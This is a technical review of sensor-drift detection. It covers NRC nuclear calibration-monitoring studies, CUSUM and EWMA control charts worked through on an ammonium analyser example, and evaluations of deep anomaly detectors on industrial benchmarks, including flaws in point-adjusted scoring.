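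The rule also depends on a realistic uncertainty estimate. Across the 13 sensors in that test, the autoencoder's nominal 95% bands contained the filtered readings only 26% of the time, compared with 88% for kernel regression and 91% for MSET.

### Drifted or stuck sensors in the training data

All of these models assume that the training data are free of faults. NRC's third volume deliberately broke this assumption by adding a drift to one pressuriser sensor, starting a third of the way through the training data and reaching three standard deviations by the end. It then evaluated the model on healthy data.

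The model scored better than the original. The smallest detectable drift in the drifted sensor appeared to fall from 0.36% to 0.27% of span, and the errors in all three estimates decreased. The share of residuals inside the uncertainty bands dropped slightly below 95%, but this was also true of one sensor in the original model. The only clear sign of trouble was that the drifted sensor's correlation with the other two had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.64. Recognizing this sign required knowing that the correlation should be high, and a smaller drift might not have lowered it noticeably.

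A stuck sensor can be harder to find. When the researchers froze the same pressuriser sensor at its mean for half the training data, its correlations with the others stayed above 0.95 because the water level normally varied little. A check for repeated values would have found the fault. Adding outliers to 30 of the 30,000 training samples raised the smallest detectable drift for another pressuriser sensor from 0.25% to 2.36%.

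If a sensor drifts during the training period, the model learns some of that drift as normal. Suppose staff clean the ammonium analyser every 30 days, and its error grows from 0 to 3 mg/L between cleanings throughout training. The model then learns the average error, 1.5 mg/L, as the normal offset between the two signals, with a wider scatter around it. This raises the PCA model's limit at 5% false alarms from 3.1 to about 5 mg/L, so if the analyser later goes uncleaned, the model detects the drift on day 50 instead of day 31. A freshly cleaned analyser also looks 1.5 mg/L too high to the model.

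### Readings outside the training range

NRC's third volume also tested the models on readings from lower reactor power, which the training data didn't cover. For the pressuriser sensors, auto-sensitivity fell to 0.011 or less. Low auto-sensitivity is normally a good sign, but these estimates were useless because their uncertainty had risen to about 24% of span and the smallest detectable drift to about 30%. A kernel regression estimate is an average of stored samples, so it can't move beyond their range however the plant changes.

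Auto-sensitivity therefore means little without a measure of accuracy. A model that always outputs 25 mg/L for ammonium has S = 0, but its residual contains all the ordinary variation in the water.

The study recommends a separate check that rates an estimate's reliability as zero if the readings fall outside the training range, and otherwise by their similarity to the nearest stored sample. This check is itself a novelty detector, so it can show that the plant has entered unfamiliar conditions, but it would usually accept an ammonium reading of 22 mg/L.

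### Remedies and their cost in accuracy

The simplest remedy is to leave each sensor out of its own estimate, which makes its auto-sensitivity zero. For the ammonium analyser, this raises the typical difference between estimate and healthy reading from 0.79 to 1.56 mg/L, because the model loses its most informative input. If the alarm limit is set from healthy residuals, the model doesn't detect the drift any sooner. The drift also distorts the estimate of the other signal, which now depends entirely on the analyser and has a cross-sensitivity of 0.95.

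A third comparable sensor makes it possible to identify the faulty one. If each sensor's estimate is the average of the other two readings, a drift of d changes the faulty sensor's residual by d and the healthy sensors' residuals by −d/2.

Denoising training is less drastic. It adds random errors to the inputs but keeps the original readings as targets, so the model learns to rely less on any one sensor. For a linear model of the ammonium pair with no compression, errors of variance q in the analyser's input give

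S = 0.0975/(0.0975 + q)

Here q is in squared standard deviations of the training readings, and 0.0975 is the share of ammonium's variance that the second signal can't predict (1 − 0.95²). With no added error, S is 1 and the model copies the analyser. S falls to 0.71 when the added errors have a standard deviation of 1 mg/L, and to 0.21 when it is 3 mg/L.

At S = 0.21, the estimate follows only 0.6 mg/L of a 3 mg/L drift, so it is much more useful to a controller than the raw reading. But the typical difference between the estimate and a healthy reading rises to 1.2 mg/L. A fixed alarm limit of 1.5 mg/L would now detect the drift at 1.9 mg/L, on day 19, but it would also give false alarms on 22% of healthy readings. Resetting the limit to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy readings brings the smallest detectable drift back to 3.1 mg/L.

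Kernel regression can also use a distance that gives less weight to a bad input. NRC's third volume reports that adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones had little effect on the nine-sensor model. A "robust" distance that drops the largest squared difference worked better, reducing both auto-sensitivity and cross-sensitivity in both models with a small loss of accuracy. This works best once the faulty sensor differs more from the stored samples than any healthy sensor does. Early in a slow drift, the largest difference may come from a healthy sensor, in which case the method drops the wrong one.

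An older program for redundant sensors has a similar limitation. It weights each sensor by how many of the others it agrees with, within a tolerance. While three equally weighted sensors agree, a drift of d in one moves their average by d/3. The program excludes the faulty sensor only after the drift exceeds the tolerance. It can't detect a drift that all the sensors share, though the NRC points out that ordinary calibration offers limited protection against that too.

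### What regulators required and what plants did

The industry proposed calibrating at least one sensor in each redundant group at every refuelling outage, instead of all of them, and monitoring the rest with software. No sensor would go more than eight years without calibration. As NRC's first volume recounts, the regulator objected that such monitoring doesn't test an instrument over its full range, including the value at which it must trigger a shutdown. The software's estimates are also less accurate than the references used in calibration and can't be traced to measurement standards, and technicians would inspect the instruments less often.

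In 2000 the NRC accepted the general concept but set 14 requirements for plants that wanted longer calibration intervals. Plants had to quantify the uncertainty of the estimates and account for it in their alarm limits or safety calculations. If the method could not distinguish instrument drift from a real change in the process, the plant needed administrative controls to compensate. Plants also had to define when a sensor was acceptable, when it needed calibration and when it was inoperable. For readings in the acceptable zone, they needed 95%/95% confidence that the drift was within the amount assumed in the safety calculations.

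Checking sensors only occasionally reduces the permitted drift further, because a sensor may keep drifting until the next check. The NRC calculates that a plant that refuels every 18 months and runs the check every three months can use only 15/18 of the normal drift allowance.

Two American plants, Catawba and V. C. Summer, installed the program for redundant sensors but used it for performance monitoring and troubleshooting, not to extend calibration intervals. Most plants, including these two, later moved to autoencoders, kernel regression or MSET. In Britain, Sizewell B used a system that filters out noise to reveal slow drift. However, *Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Sensor Calibration Monitoring in Nuclear Power Plants* (Ramuhalli, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reported that on-line monitoring was still not widely used, and identified the need for better estimates of its uncertainty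 as a key reason.

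## How much sooner do CUSUM and EWMA detect a drift, and at what cost in false alarms?

On the ammonium residual, a CUSUM or EWMA chart raises its first alarm after about 17 or 18 days of drift on average, when the analyser reads about 1.8 mg/L too low. A chart that judges each day's residual separately takes about 27 days. These figures are for charts set to give one false alarm every 465 days. The residual is the analyser's reading minus the value predicted from the second signal, and its standard deviation is 1.56 mg/L.

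These figures assume independent residuals and an exactly known baseline. Without those conditions, false alarms can become many times more frequent.

### How the charts add up evidence

Over n independent samples, a lasting shift of δ standard deviations adds up to nδ, while the standard deviation of the summed noise grows only to √n. The ratio of shift to noise is therefore δ√n. A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to see in one sample, but after 36 samples the summed shift is three times the standard deviation of the summed noise.

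A plain running sum would also wander a long way from zero on noise alone, which is why the CUSUM subtracts the allowance k and never falls below zero. If yₜ is the residual minus its normal mean, divided by its normal standard deviation, the upward sum is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

The downward sum uses −yₜ instead, and the chart raises an alarm when either sum passes a limit h. In the ammonium example, k = 0.5 and h = 5 correspond to 0.78 and 7.8 mg/L.

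Machine-learning software uses the same sum in the Page–Hinkley test, though *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) notes that the test sets its baseline differently. Some packages, including the one used in *Online Meta-Recommendation of CUSUM Hyperparameters for Enhanced Drift Detection*, call the allowance k "drift", and raising it makes the chart less sensitive to slow drift.

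The EWMA chart tracks the weighted average zₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁ and raises an alarm when zₜ leaves the band ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The square root is the standard deviation of zₜ in normal operation, and L sets the width of the band. With λ = 0.154, zₜ has the same variance as a plain average of 12 samples, the window length that worked best for the PCA difference.

*Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) gives an example from escalator maintenance records. The CUSUM had passed 5.5 by the 16th observation, high enough to trigger an alarm even at a limit that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The single-sample chart raised no alarm, even at a limit that allows one false alarm in 50 observations, because no individual value was extreme.

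### Run lengths with and without a fault

The average run lengths below, in samples, come from the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* and are for a sudden, lasting shift.

| Shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | Single sample, limit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (false alarms) | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 40 | 155 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
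| 2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts detect a shift of one standard deviation in about a quarter as many samples as the single-sample chart, and they also give fewer false alarms. They are no longer faster when the shift is three standard deviations, because each sample then has an even chance of exceeding the single-sample chart's limit.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms much rarer and adds little delay. SAS Institute's *XCHART Statement* (1999), a software manual, lists the average number of samples between false alarms for a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 as 168 at h = 4, 465 at h = 5 and 1,277 at h = 6. With a reading every 15 minutes, 465 samples between false alarms means one about every five days on average. By the delay formula derived below, raising h from 4 to 6 postpones the ammonium alarm by only about two and a half days.

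If operators are certain that the fault is downward, they can drop the upward sum. This doubles the interval between false alarms at h = 5 to 931 samples.

The textbook also describes a head start, which sets both sums to h/2 after a restart. The head start cuts the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.4, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430. This faster detection is useful if a repair might have failed. It does little for gradual fouling, because the sensor is most accurate just after cleaning and the head start has usually faded before the error is large.

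### Optimal for a step change

Lorden proposed comparing charts that have at least a chosen average interval between false alarms, and judging each by its worst average delay in detecting a change, over all times at which the change could happen and all data that could precede it. Lorden proved in 1971 that the CUSUM is optimal by this standard in the limit where false alarms become very rare, according to Moustakides's *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent data.

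The theorem concerns a step. Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, states the setting plainly: the samples follow one distribution before the change and a single other one from then on. The optimal CUSUM must also know both. For a bell curve whose mean jumps by δ standard deviations, each sample adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is

δy − δ²/2 = δ(y − δ/2)

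This is a CUSUM with k = δ/2, which is why the usual advice is to set the allowance k at half the shift one wants to detect. In a drift, δ starts near zero and keeps growing, so no fixed k is right throughout.

*Comparison of EWMA, CUSUM and Shiryayev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting a Shift* (Srivastava and Wu) found the EWMA less efficient than the CUSUM for step changes when false alarms are rare. The published results for ramps show little difference between the two.

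### The delay for a steady drift

The delay is easy to approximate by ignoring the noise. Suppose the drift adds r standard deviations per sample, so that after t samples the error is rt. The CUSUM stays at zero until the error exceeds the allowance, which happens at t = k/r. After another s samples, each sample adds about rs to the sum, and the total is about rs²/2. This reaches h when s = √(2h/r), so

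delay ≈ k/r + √(2h/r)

In the ammonium example, r is 0.1/1.56 = 0.064. The two terms are 7.8 and 12.5 days, so the alarm comes after about 20 days, when the analyser reads 2.0 mg/L too low.

Published run lengths show where the approximation holds. *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, a statistical software documentation page by Knoth, reproduces run lengths from Zou, Liu and Wang for three one-sided charts. Each chart averages about 1,730 samples between false alarms.

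| Drift per sample (standard deviations) | k = 0.25, h = 9.66 | k = 0.5, h = 5.62 | k = 0.75, h = 3.904 | Formula for k = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 86.6 | 98.6 | 112 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 83.5 |
| 0.05 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 25.0 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

The formula always overestimates the time to an alarm, because noise sometimes carries the sum over the limit early. The overestimate is 16% at a drift of 0.05 but almost 50% at 0.005. Interpolating in the table gives an ammonium alarm at about 19 days with h = 5.62, so with h = 5 it should be close to 18 days.

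The choice of k makes little difference at 0.05 standard deviations per sample, where the three charts detect the drift within about one sample of each other. A small k is better for very slow drifts because the sum starts growing sooner.

When the error grows at a steady rate, an EWMA lags behind it by about (1 − λ)/λ samples. With λ = 0.133 and L = 2.856, the lag is 6.5 days and the control limits are ±0.76 standard deviations, so the average should reach a limit after about 18 days. Published values give 17 days.

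### The single-sample chart at the same false alarm rate

A single-sample chart on the residual with a limit of 3.069 standard deviations also averages 465 days between false alarms. It flags half of the readings only once the error reaches 4.8 mg/L, on day 48. Its first alarm will probably come long before then, so the CUSUM's 18 days should be compared with the time to that first alarm.

*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) made that comparison. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* reproduces the results for single-sample charts, and Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift* gives the EWMA results. The table shows the average time to the first alarm and the error by then, interpolated between the published drift rates and converted to the ammonium example.

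| Chart on the residual | Drift of 0.1 mg/L a day | Drift of 0.01 mg/L a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single sample | 27 days (2.7 mg/L) | 126 days (1.3 mg/L) |
| Single sample, plus an alarm when four of the last five are high or low | 21 days (2.1 mg/L) | 97 days (1.0 mg/L) |
| EWMA, λ = 0.133 | 17 days (1.7 mg/L) | 71 days (0.7 mg/L) |

The EWMA detects drift about ten days sooner on a neglected sensor and almost two months sooner on one that staff clean regularly. The simple four-of-five rule provides more than half of that gain.

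Some of the apparent speed on the slow drift comes from false alarms, because these averages include every alarm after the drift begins, whatever caused it. With one false alarm every 465 days on average, an analyser with no drift would still have about a 14% chance of an alarm within 71 days.

### Charts built for trends

If the drift started on a known date, a chart can test for a ramp directly. Let yⱼ be the standardised residual j days after the start. The slope that fits best is Σjyⱼ/Σj², and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at that slope is

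(Σjyⱼ)² / (2Σj²)

When the start date is unknown, a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart computes this for every possible date and uses the largest value. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared five charts on linear trends and found that the GLR chart for trends performed best overall when false alarms were very rare. At more practical false alarm rates, a generalised EWMA was also a good choice across drifts of different sizes.

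*The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, points out that a GLR chart needs no tuning beyond its alarm limit and estimates both when the drift began and how fast it is. These estimates give it an advantage over the CUSUM in deciding which past data to distrust. The usual CUSUM estimate of a shift is k + h/N, where N is the number of samples since the sum was last zero. For the ammonium ramp, this gives 1.4 mg/L at the alarm on day 20, when the error is 2.0 mg/L. The CUSUM also dates the start of the drift to day 8 instead of day 0.

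However, no chart that uses only these daily residuals can reliably detect this drift in its first ten days. By day 10, the ramp in the ammonium residual stands out from the noise by only 1.3 standard deviations. Even the best possible test, which knows the drift's start date and direction, catches it just 14% of the time at a 1% false alarm rate. By day 18, the ramp stands out by 2.9 standard deviations, and the same test catches it 73% of the time.

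CUSUM is also harder to compute when the data keep changing after the drift begins. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) shows that it then has no simple recursion, because each new sample can change which start time fits best. The paper's version therefore searches only a limited window of recent start times. For a slow drift, that window has to be long, or the chart discards the early part of the drift.

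### Raw readings and residuals

A CUSUM on the raw ammonium reading detects the drift later because the reading includes all the ordinary variation in the water. The reading's standard deviation is 5 mg/L, so the same drift is only 0.02 standard deviations a day. The delay formula gives 47 days instead of 20, by which time the sensor error is 4.7 mg/L. For the EWMA, the published values give about 35 days instead of 17.

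The raw chart also responds to real changes in the water. If mean ammonium rises by 2.5 mg/L (half a standard deviation) for a few months, the average time to an alarm falls from 465 days to 38. The readings have changed, but the analyser is working perfectly, so this is a false alarm for anyone deciding whether to clean the probe. Subtracting a prediction made from the second signal removes the changes that both signals share.

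### Autocorrelated residuals

Consecutive residuals are rarely independent. If each has a correlation φ with the one before, and the correlation fades geometrically, the variance of a long sum grows by a factor of

(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

Correlation between readings multiplies the variance of the CUSUM's accumulated sum by 3 when φ is 0.5, and by 19 when φ is 0.9. A CUSUM with limits meant for independent data can then raise an alarm on slow noise when there is no shift. Treating the sum as a random walk with three times the variance suggests a false alarm roughly every 20 samples at φ = 0.5, instead of every 465. A single-sample chart is much less affected, because correlation leaves the spread of individual readings unchanged.

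Engineers can roughly restore the original false alarm rate by widening the limits. At φ = 0.5, this means multiplying both k and h by √3. The ammonium alarm then comes after about 30 days instead of 20, when the error has reached 3 mg/L.

Another common remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. This works with any pattern of correlation, but Zhang warns in *Comparisons of Control Charts for Autocorrelated Data* that a single-sample chart of such errors sometimes detects less than a chart of the original data. As with CVDA, the prediction removes most of a lasting offset. With φ = 0.9, the offset relative to the noise falls to less than a quarter of its original size.

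The readings in the ammonium example also combine slow changes in the water with independent instrument noise. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation* calculates run lengths for this kind of process. An engineer who knows only the correlation between neighbouring readings may underestimate how long the slow changes last and so set the limits too tight.

### Seasons and estimated baselines

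The relation between the two ammonium signals might change with the seasons. Suppose temperature moves the residual up and down by 0.78 mg/L, or half a standard deviation, over a year. The offset then stays above 87% of its maximum for about two months around each peak. The chart takes 38 days on average to detect a lasting shift of this size, so it will probably raise an alarm every summer and every winter. Raising k would prevent these alarms, but the chart would then miss any drift until it exceeded the seasonal change.

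Charts also need the sensor's mean and standard deviation under normal conditions, which engineers estimate from past data. If the estimated mean is wrong by a quarter of a standard deviation, the SAS tables give 139 samples between false alarms instead of 465. An error at least that large happens about one time in four with 20 independent days of baseline data, and almost never with a full year.

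Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A Head-to-Head Comparative Study of Control Charts based on Estimated Parameters*, simulated 50,000 baselines for charts designed to average 200 samples between false alarms. With 50 single readings per baseline, the true average reached about 2,500 samples for some baselines on the single-sample chart and about 1,000 on the EWMA, with the CUSUM in between. An error in the estimated mean hardly affected the single-sample chart but made false alarms more frequent on the CUSUM and EWMA, which are designed to detect small shifts. Overestimating the standard deviation made all three charts less sensitive.

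*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average run length goes up. A few insensitive charts with very long run lengths are enough to raise the average over many baselines, so that average can hide the increase in early false alarms.

The amount of baseline data needed depends on the chart. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which designs a CUSUM for short production runs, recommends at least 100 baseline groups of samples. With 25 groups, the average run length ranged from about 24 to 31 instead of the intended 30.

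A self-starting CUSUM avoids a separate baseline by updating its estimates with each new reading. *CUSUM ARL* (2019) argues that this completely solves the estimation problem if users collect fresh warm-up data after every alarm. That argument concerns false alarms, but a baseline that keeps updating can also absorb a slow drift.

Past drift in the baseline causes a different error. *Linac performance benchmarking* examined routine checks of radiotherapy machines, whose beam output tends to drift in one direction until staff adjust it. This repeated drift and adjustment inflated the control limits computed from the records. For one type of beam, the highest upper limit allowed a 7.68% change in output, which is unlikely to represent machines in clinical use, according to the paper.

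### Recent tests on drifting instruments

In *Data-Driven Calibration and Reference-Free Drift Detection for Multi-Modal Sensor Systems*, Mohandas Sivakumar, Segers and colleagues (2026) tested these charts on five air-quality devices in and near Brussels, with 9 to 68 days of data each. For each sensor without an outside reference, they trained a model to predict its reading from the device's other sensors. They then added a linear drift to that sensor and monitored the residual with CUSUM, EWMA and other statistical tests. An alarm required 15 consecutive samples.

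The combination worked well for ultraviolet light, for fine particles, and for temperature and humidity, which each device measures twice. For air pressure, which the other sensors predict poorly, it flagged only 2% of the faulty samples. It detected faults in light-level sensors much better on devices that also measured ultraviolet. This matches the ammonium calculation, in which the second signal halves the delay.

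The monitor raised false alarms on an average of 34% of healthy carbon dioxide samples and 32% of healthy samples for volatile organic compounds. On one device, the carbon dioxide figure was 87%. The researchers had allowed a false alarm rate of up to 30% while tuning, which they say is too high in practice. A stricter limit would reduce detection and lengthen the delay, which they did not report.

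The drift was also large, growing to a quarter of the range of each sensor's test data. For the ammonium analyser, a quarter of the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles would be 5.8 mg/L, almost twice the error on day 30. Detecting such a large drift is therefore weak evidence that a method would detect smaller ones, and the researchers caution that an artificial ramp isn't the same as real sensor ageing.

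Laboratories also use CUSUMs to track instruments without raising alarms. *Accounting for longitudinal peak quality metrics with MSstats+ enhances differential analysis* describes software for mass spectrometry, which identifies proteins by the masses of their fragments. The software computes upward and downward CUSUMs for each quality measure, plus a third for growing variability, and combines them into an anomaly score for later analysis. It standardises each measure using all the runs in an experiment, including any affected by drift. A drift that lasts the whole experiment therefore shifts the mean and increases the standard deviation that serve as the baseline for the CUSUMs.

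## How have deep anomaly detectors performed on industrial data and slow faults?

Deep anomaly detectors now beat simple statistical methods on a large public benchmark, but there is little evidence that they can detect slow sensor drift. The industrial datasets that researchers test them on mostly contain deliberate attacks, sudden faults and real changes in the process. For years, many papers also used a scoring rule that gave random alarms almost perfect scores.

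### The main designs

A forecasting detector predicts the next values from a window of recent measurements and scores the prediction error. Reconstruction detectors include autoencoders such as USAD, whose estimates can follow a drifting sensor. Either kind can use a transformer, a network that learns how strongly each part of its input should influence the others.

Pretrained models, also called foundation models, learn from large collections of time series before they are used at a particular plant. TimesFM and Chronos learned to forecast, while MOMENT learned to fill in hidden stretches of a series.

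Other detectors, such as *PaAno* (2026), turn each short window into a list of numbers and measure its distance from stored windows of normal data. *LEAP* (2026) combines this distance with the error in predicting hidden parts of the window.

### What the industrial datasets contain

SWaT is a scaled-down water-treatment plant built for security research, with 51 sensors and actuators. WADI is a similar testbed for water distribution. 3W, from the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, mixes real records of offshore wells with simulated and hand-drawn ones. The fourth dataset is the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

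| Dataset | Anomalies | Abrupt or deliberate | Slow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWaT | 41 attacks | All deliberate | A few ramps, lasting minutes |
| WADI | 15 segments | All deliberate | No natural drift |
| 3W | Eight kinds of event | Several kinds, such as a safety valve closing | At least one kind, mineral scale building up in a valve |
| Tennessee Eastman | 21 faults | 7 steps, 5 random variations, 3 valve faults | 1 drift in reaction kinetics (5 faults have unknown causes) |

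The counts for the two water testbeds come from *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021). None of the four datasets includes a labelled case of a sensor drifting through ordinary ageing or fouling. The slow events in 3W and the drift in Tennessee Eastman are real changes in the process. The ramps in SWaT are false readings, but they are fast. In one attack, a tank-level reading rose by 1 mm every second.

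Anomalies in SWaT last about 31 minutes on average, according to the website of *The Elephant in the Room* (2024). One long attack raises that average. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) reports that it lasted almost ten hours and accounts for about 65% of the anomalous time steps.

### Easy anomalies and doubtful labels

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular datasets from Yahoo, NASA and others. They found wrong labels, anomalies that were too easy to detect or too common, and a tendency for anomalies to come at the end of a series, which a detector could exploit by guessing that the final samples are anomalous.

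A problem is considered trivial here if one line of basic code can solve it. By this standard, 316 of Yahoo's 367 series (86%) were trivial. In about half of the NASA cases, the values changed by several orders of magnitude.

The code that solved the Yahoo series raises an alarm when the change from one sample to the next is unusually large. This rule would be useless for the ammonium analyser, because the drift shifts the change between two daily readings by only 0.1 mg/L, while that change has a standard deviation of 7.1 mg/L. A high score on the Yahoo data is therefore very weak evidence that a detector can find slow drift.

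The labels had problems too. In one Yahoo series, two sudden drops in the signal were almost identical, but only one had an anomaly label.

Wu and Keogh also give an example of why an alarm's timing matters. Suppose a weakening pump spoils ten batches in a row. A detector that flags the first bad batch could save all ten, while one that flags only the last could save one. Both detectors get the same score if the metric simply counts detected anomalies.

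### Point adjustment

Researchers often summarise a detector's alarms with the F1 score. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of faulty samples that the detector flags:

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of faulty samples flagged, FP the number of healthy samples flagged, and FN the number of faulty samples missed.

Before this score is computed, point adjustment counts every sample in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags any of them. The reasoning is that one alarm may be enough for operators to react in time (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series*, 2022).

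Suppose someone tests a detector on 250 days of ammonium readings, and the analyser drifts during the last 30. If the detector raises an alarm on a random 4% of days, regardless of the readings, it flags on average about nine healthy days and one faulty day.

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty days flagged | 1 | 30 |
| Healthy days flagged | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty days missed | 29 | 0 |
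| Precision | 10% | 77% |
| Recall | 3% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The detector has a 71% chance of flagging at least one of the 30 faulty days. More frequent readings make it look even better. With a reading every 15 minutes, the drift covers 2,880 samples, and a detector that flags one sample in 1,000 at random has a 94% chance of flagging at least one of them. When it does, its adjusted F1 is about 0.996.

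Kim and colleagues found the same effect on real data. A random score had an adjusted F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, compared with 0.216 and 0.109 without adjustment. A detector that flagged every sample in SWaT would also score about 0.216, since roughly 12% of the samples are anomalous. Kim and colleagues also found that, without the adjustment, an untrained network did about as well as existing methods, so the scoring rule wasn't the only problem.

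Point adjustment also hides detection delay in slow drift. An alarm on day 30, when the analyser reads 3 mg/L too low, scores the same as one on day 1.

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a stricter version that gives credit only if an alarm comes within the first k samples of the anomaly. But a limit suited to sudden faults may be impossible to meet when the fault is a slow drift. If k covers seven days, the analyser's error is at most 0.7 mg/L by the deadline, and even the EWMA chart, which takes 17 days on average to raise an alarm, would usually fail.

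Kim and colleagues proposed a different fix, PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector flags more than K% of the segment. An EWMA alarm that lasts from day 17 to day 30 covers 47% of the drift, so the adjustment applies at K = 20 but not at K = 50. The result therefore depends on how long the drift continues in the test, since a longer test would raise that percentage.

The newer measures are less easily inflated by random scores, but some are more reliable than others. Lyu (2026) tested them on six benchmarks in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. A random detector given one attempt rarely scored close to the best real detector. When it could report the best of three attempts, it could easily get a misleadingly high score on affiliation-F1, a popular measure, for a quarter of the series. PA%K and measures based on precision and recall stayed reliable almost everywhere.

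### Results under better scoring

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Liu and Paparrizos built the TSB-AD benchmark from 1,070 series in 40 datasets, after removing series with obvious flaws. They tuned and compared 40 detectors. Their main measure, VUS-PR, is the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over different tolerances for alarms slightly before or after an anomaly. A perfect detector scores 1.

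Simple methods did surprisingly well. Sub-PCA, which applies PCA to short windows, was the best method on single signals, and more than half of the top 12 were statistical. On data with several signals, the top three were PCA and two neural networks. Complex transformers generally did worse than simpler networks.

Pretrained forecasters were good at finding single anomalous points, where TimesFM ranked first and Chronos third. They did worse on longer anomalies, where statistical methods performed best. Liu and Paparrizos attribute the weaker results mostly to forecasting one value at a time from a limited window. They also warn that the models' training data may have included the test data.

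Newer deep detectors have since scored higher than the statistical ones. *LEAP* reran many of them under the same protocol, and the table shows some of its average VUS-PR scores.

| Detector | Kind | One signal | Several signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP | Hidden-part prediction and stored windows | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| PaAno | Stored windows | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| PCA (Sub-PCA for one signal) | Statistical | 0.42 | 0.27 |
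| USAD | Autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| CNN | Forecasting network | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| MOMENT, fine-tuned | Pretrained | 0.37 | Not tested |
| TimesFM | Pretrained forecaster | 0.30 | Not tested |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Some pretrained models do better than these two. TSPulse has a published score of 0.54 on single signals, higher than Sub-PCA but lower than LEAP. *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector* (2026) identifies another, Time-RCD, as the strongest non-classical baseline in an earlier comparison. But *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that pretrained models on the TSB-AD leaderboard were also fine-tuned on the benchmark's tuning series, so their scores don't show how well they would work on a new plant without adjustment. *TAB* (2025) is a separate benchmark that also covers classical, deep and pretrained detectors.

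Published scores vary with the implementation. For data with several signals, the reruns lowered one forecasting network's score from 0.41 to 0.32 and raised USAD's from 0.30 to 0.40. Differences of a few hundredths between papers are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

The detectors also did worse on process data than their averages suggest. GHL, one group of series in TSB-AD, records temperatures and levels in three reservoirs, with anomalies in maximum temperature or pump frequency. LEAP and its five closest competitors each had a median score of 0.16 or less on GHL, but at least 0.71 on a dataset of computing-cluster records.

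TSB-AD is also a poor test of slow drift because of how Liu and Paparrizos chose the data. When they extracted single signals from larger datasets, they kept those on which detectors scored best. They also wanted anomalies that a detector could find without outside knowledge. These criteria are sensible for removing bad labels, but they would probably also remove a drifting ammonium signal, since nothing in that signal alone distinguishes the fault from a change in the water.

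VUS-PR doesn't measure detection delay either. LEAP also uses the whole recording to choose signals and scale its scores. Its published results therefore apply to analysis after the event, while a controller needs a score that uses only past readings.

### Tennessee Eastman faults

In *Learnable Faster Kernel-PCA for Nonlinear Fault Detection*, Ren, Yang and colleagues compared kernel PCA with a deep autoencoder and a new autoencoder that has PCA built into its middle layers. They trained the models on normal data from 33 process variables. As before, each test file contained 160 normal samples and then 800 faulty ones. They averaged the neural-network results over 50 runs.

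The table gives the share of faulty samples detected, followed by the share of normal samples in the same file that caused false alarms.

| Fault | Kernel PCA | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with PCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3: step in feed temperature | 12.8% / 5.0% | 10.5% / 5.2% | 4.9% / 5.2% |
| 9: random variation in feed temperature | 9.1% / 22.5% | 8.3% / 14.3% | 4.0% / 5.7% |
| 13: slow drift in reaction kinetics | 95.4% / 1.3% | 95.4% / 2.0% | 95.3% / 0.2% |

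For fault 9, all three methods raised alarms less often on faulty samples than on normal ones. For fault 3, the ordinary autoencoder raised about twice as many alarms after the fault began, but missed almost 90% of the faulty samples. The autoencoder in the earlier comparison with second-order component analysis did no better on fault 15.

All three methods detected fault 13 easily even though it is a slow drift. If the missed samples all came at the start, the alarm began after about 38 samples, or just under two hours at the benchmark's usual interval of three minutes. But this drift changes the chemical reaction, so it can affect many measurements at once, whereas a drifting sensor changes only its own reading unless a controller uses that reading.

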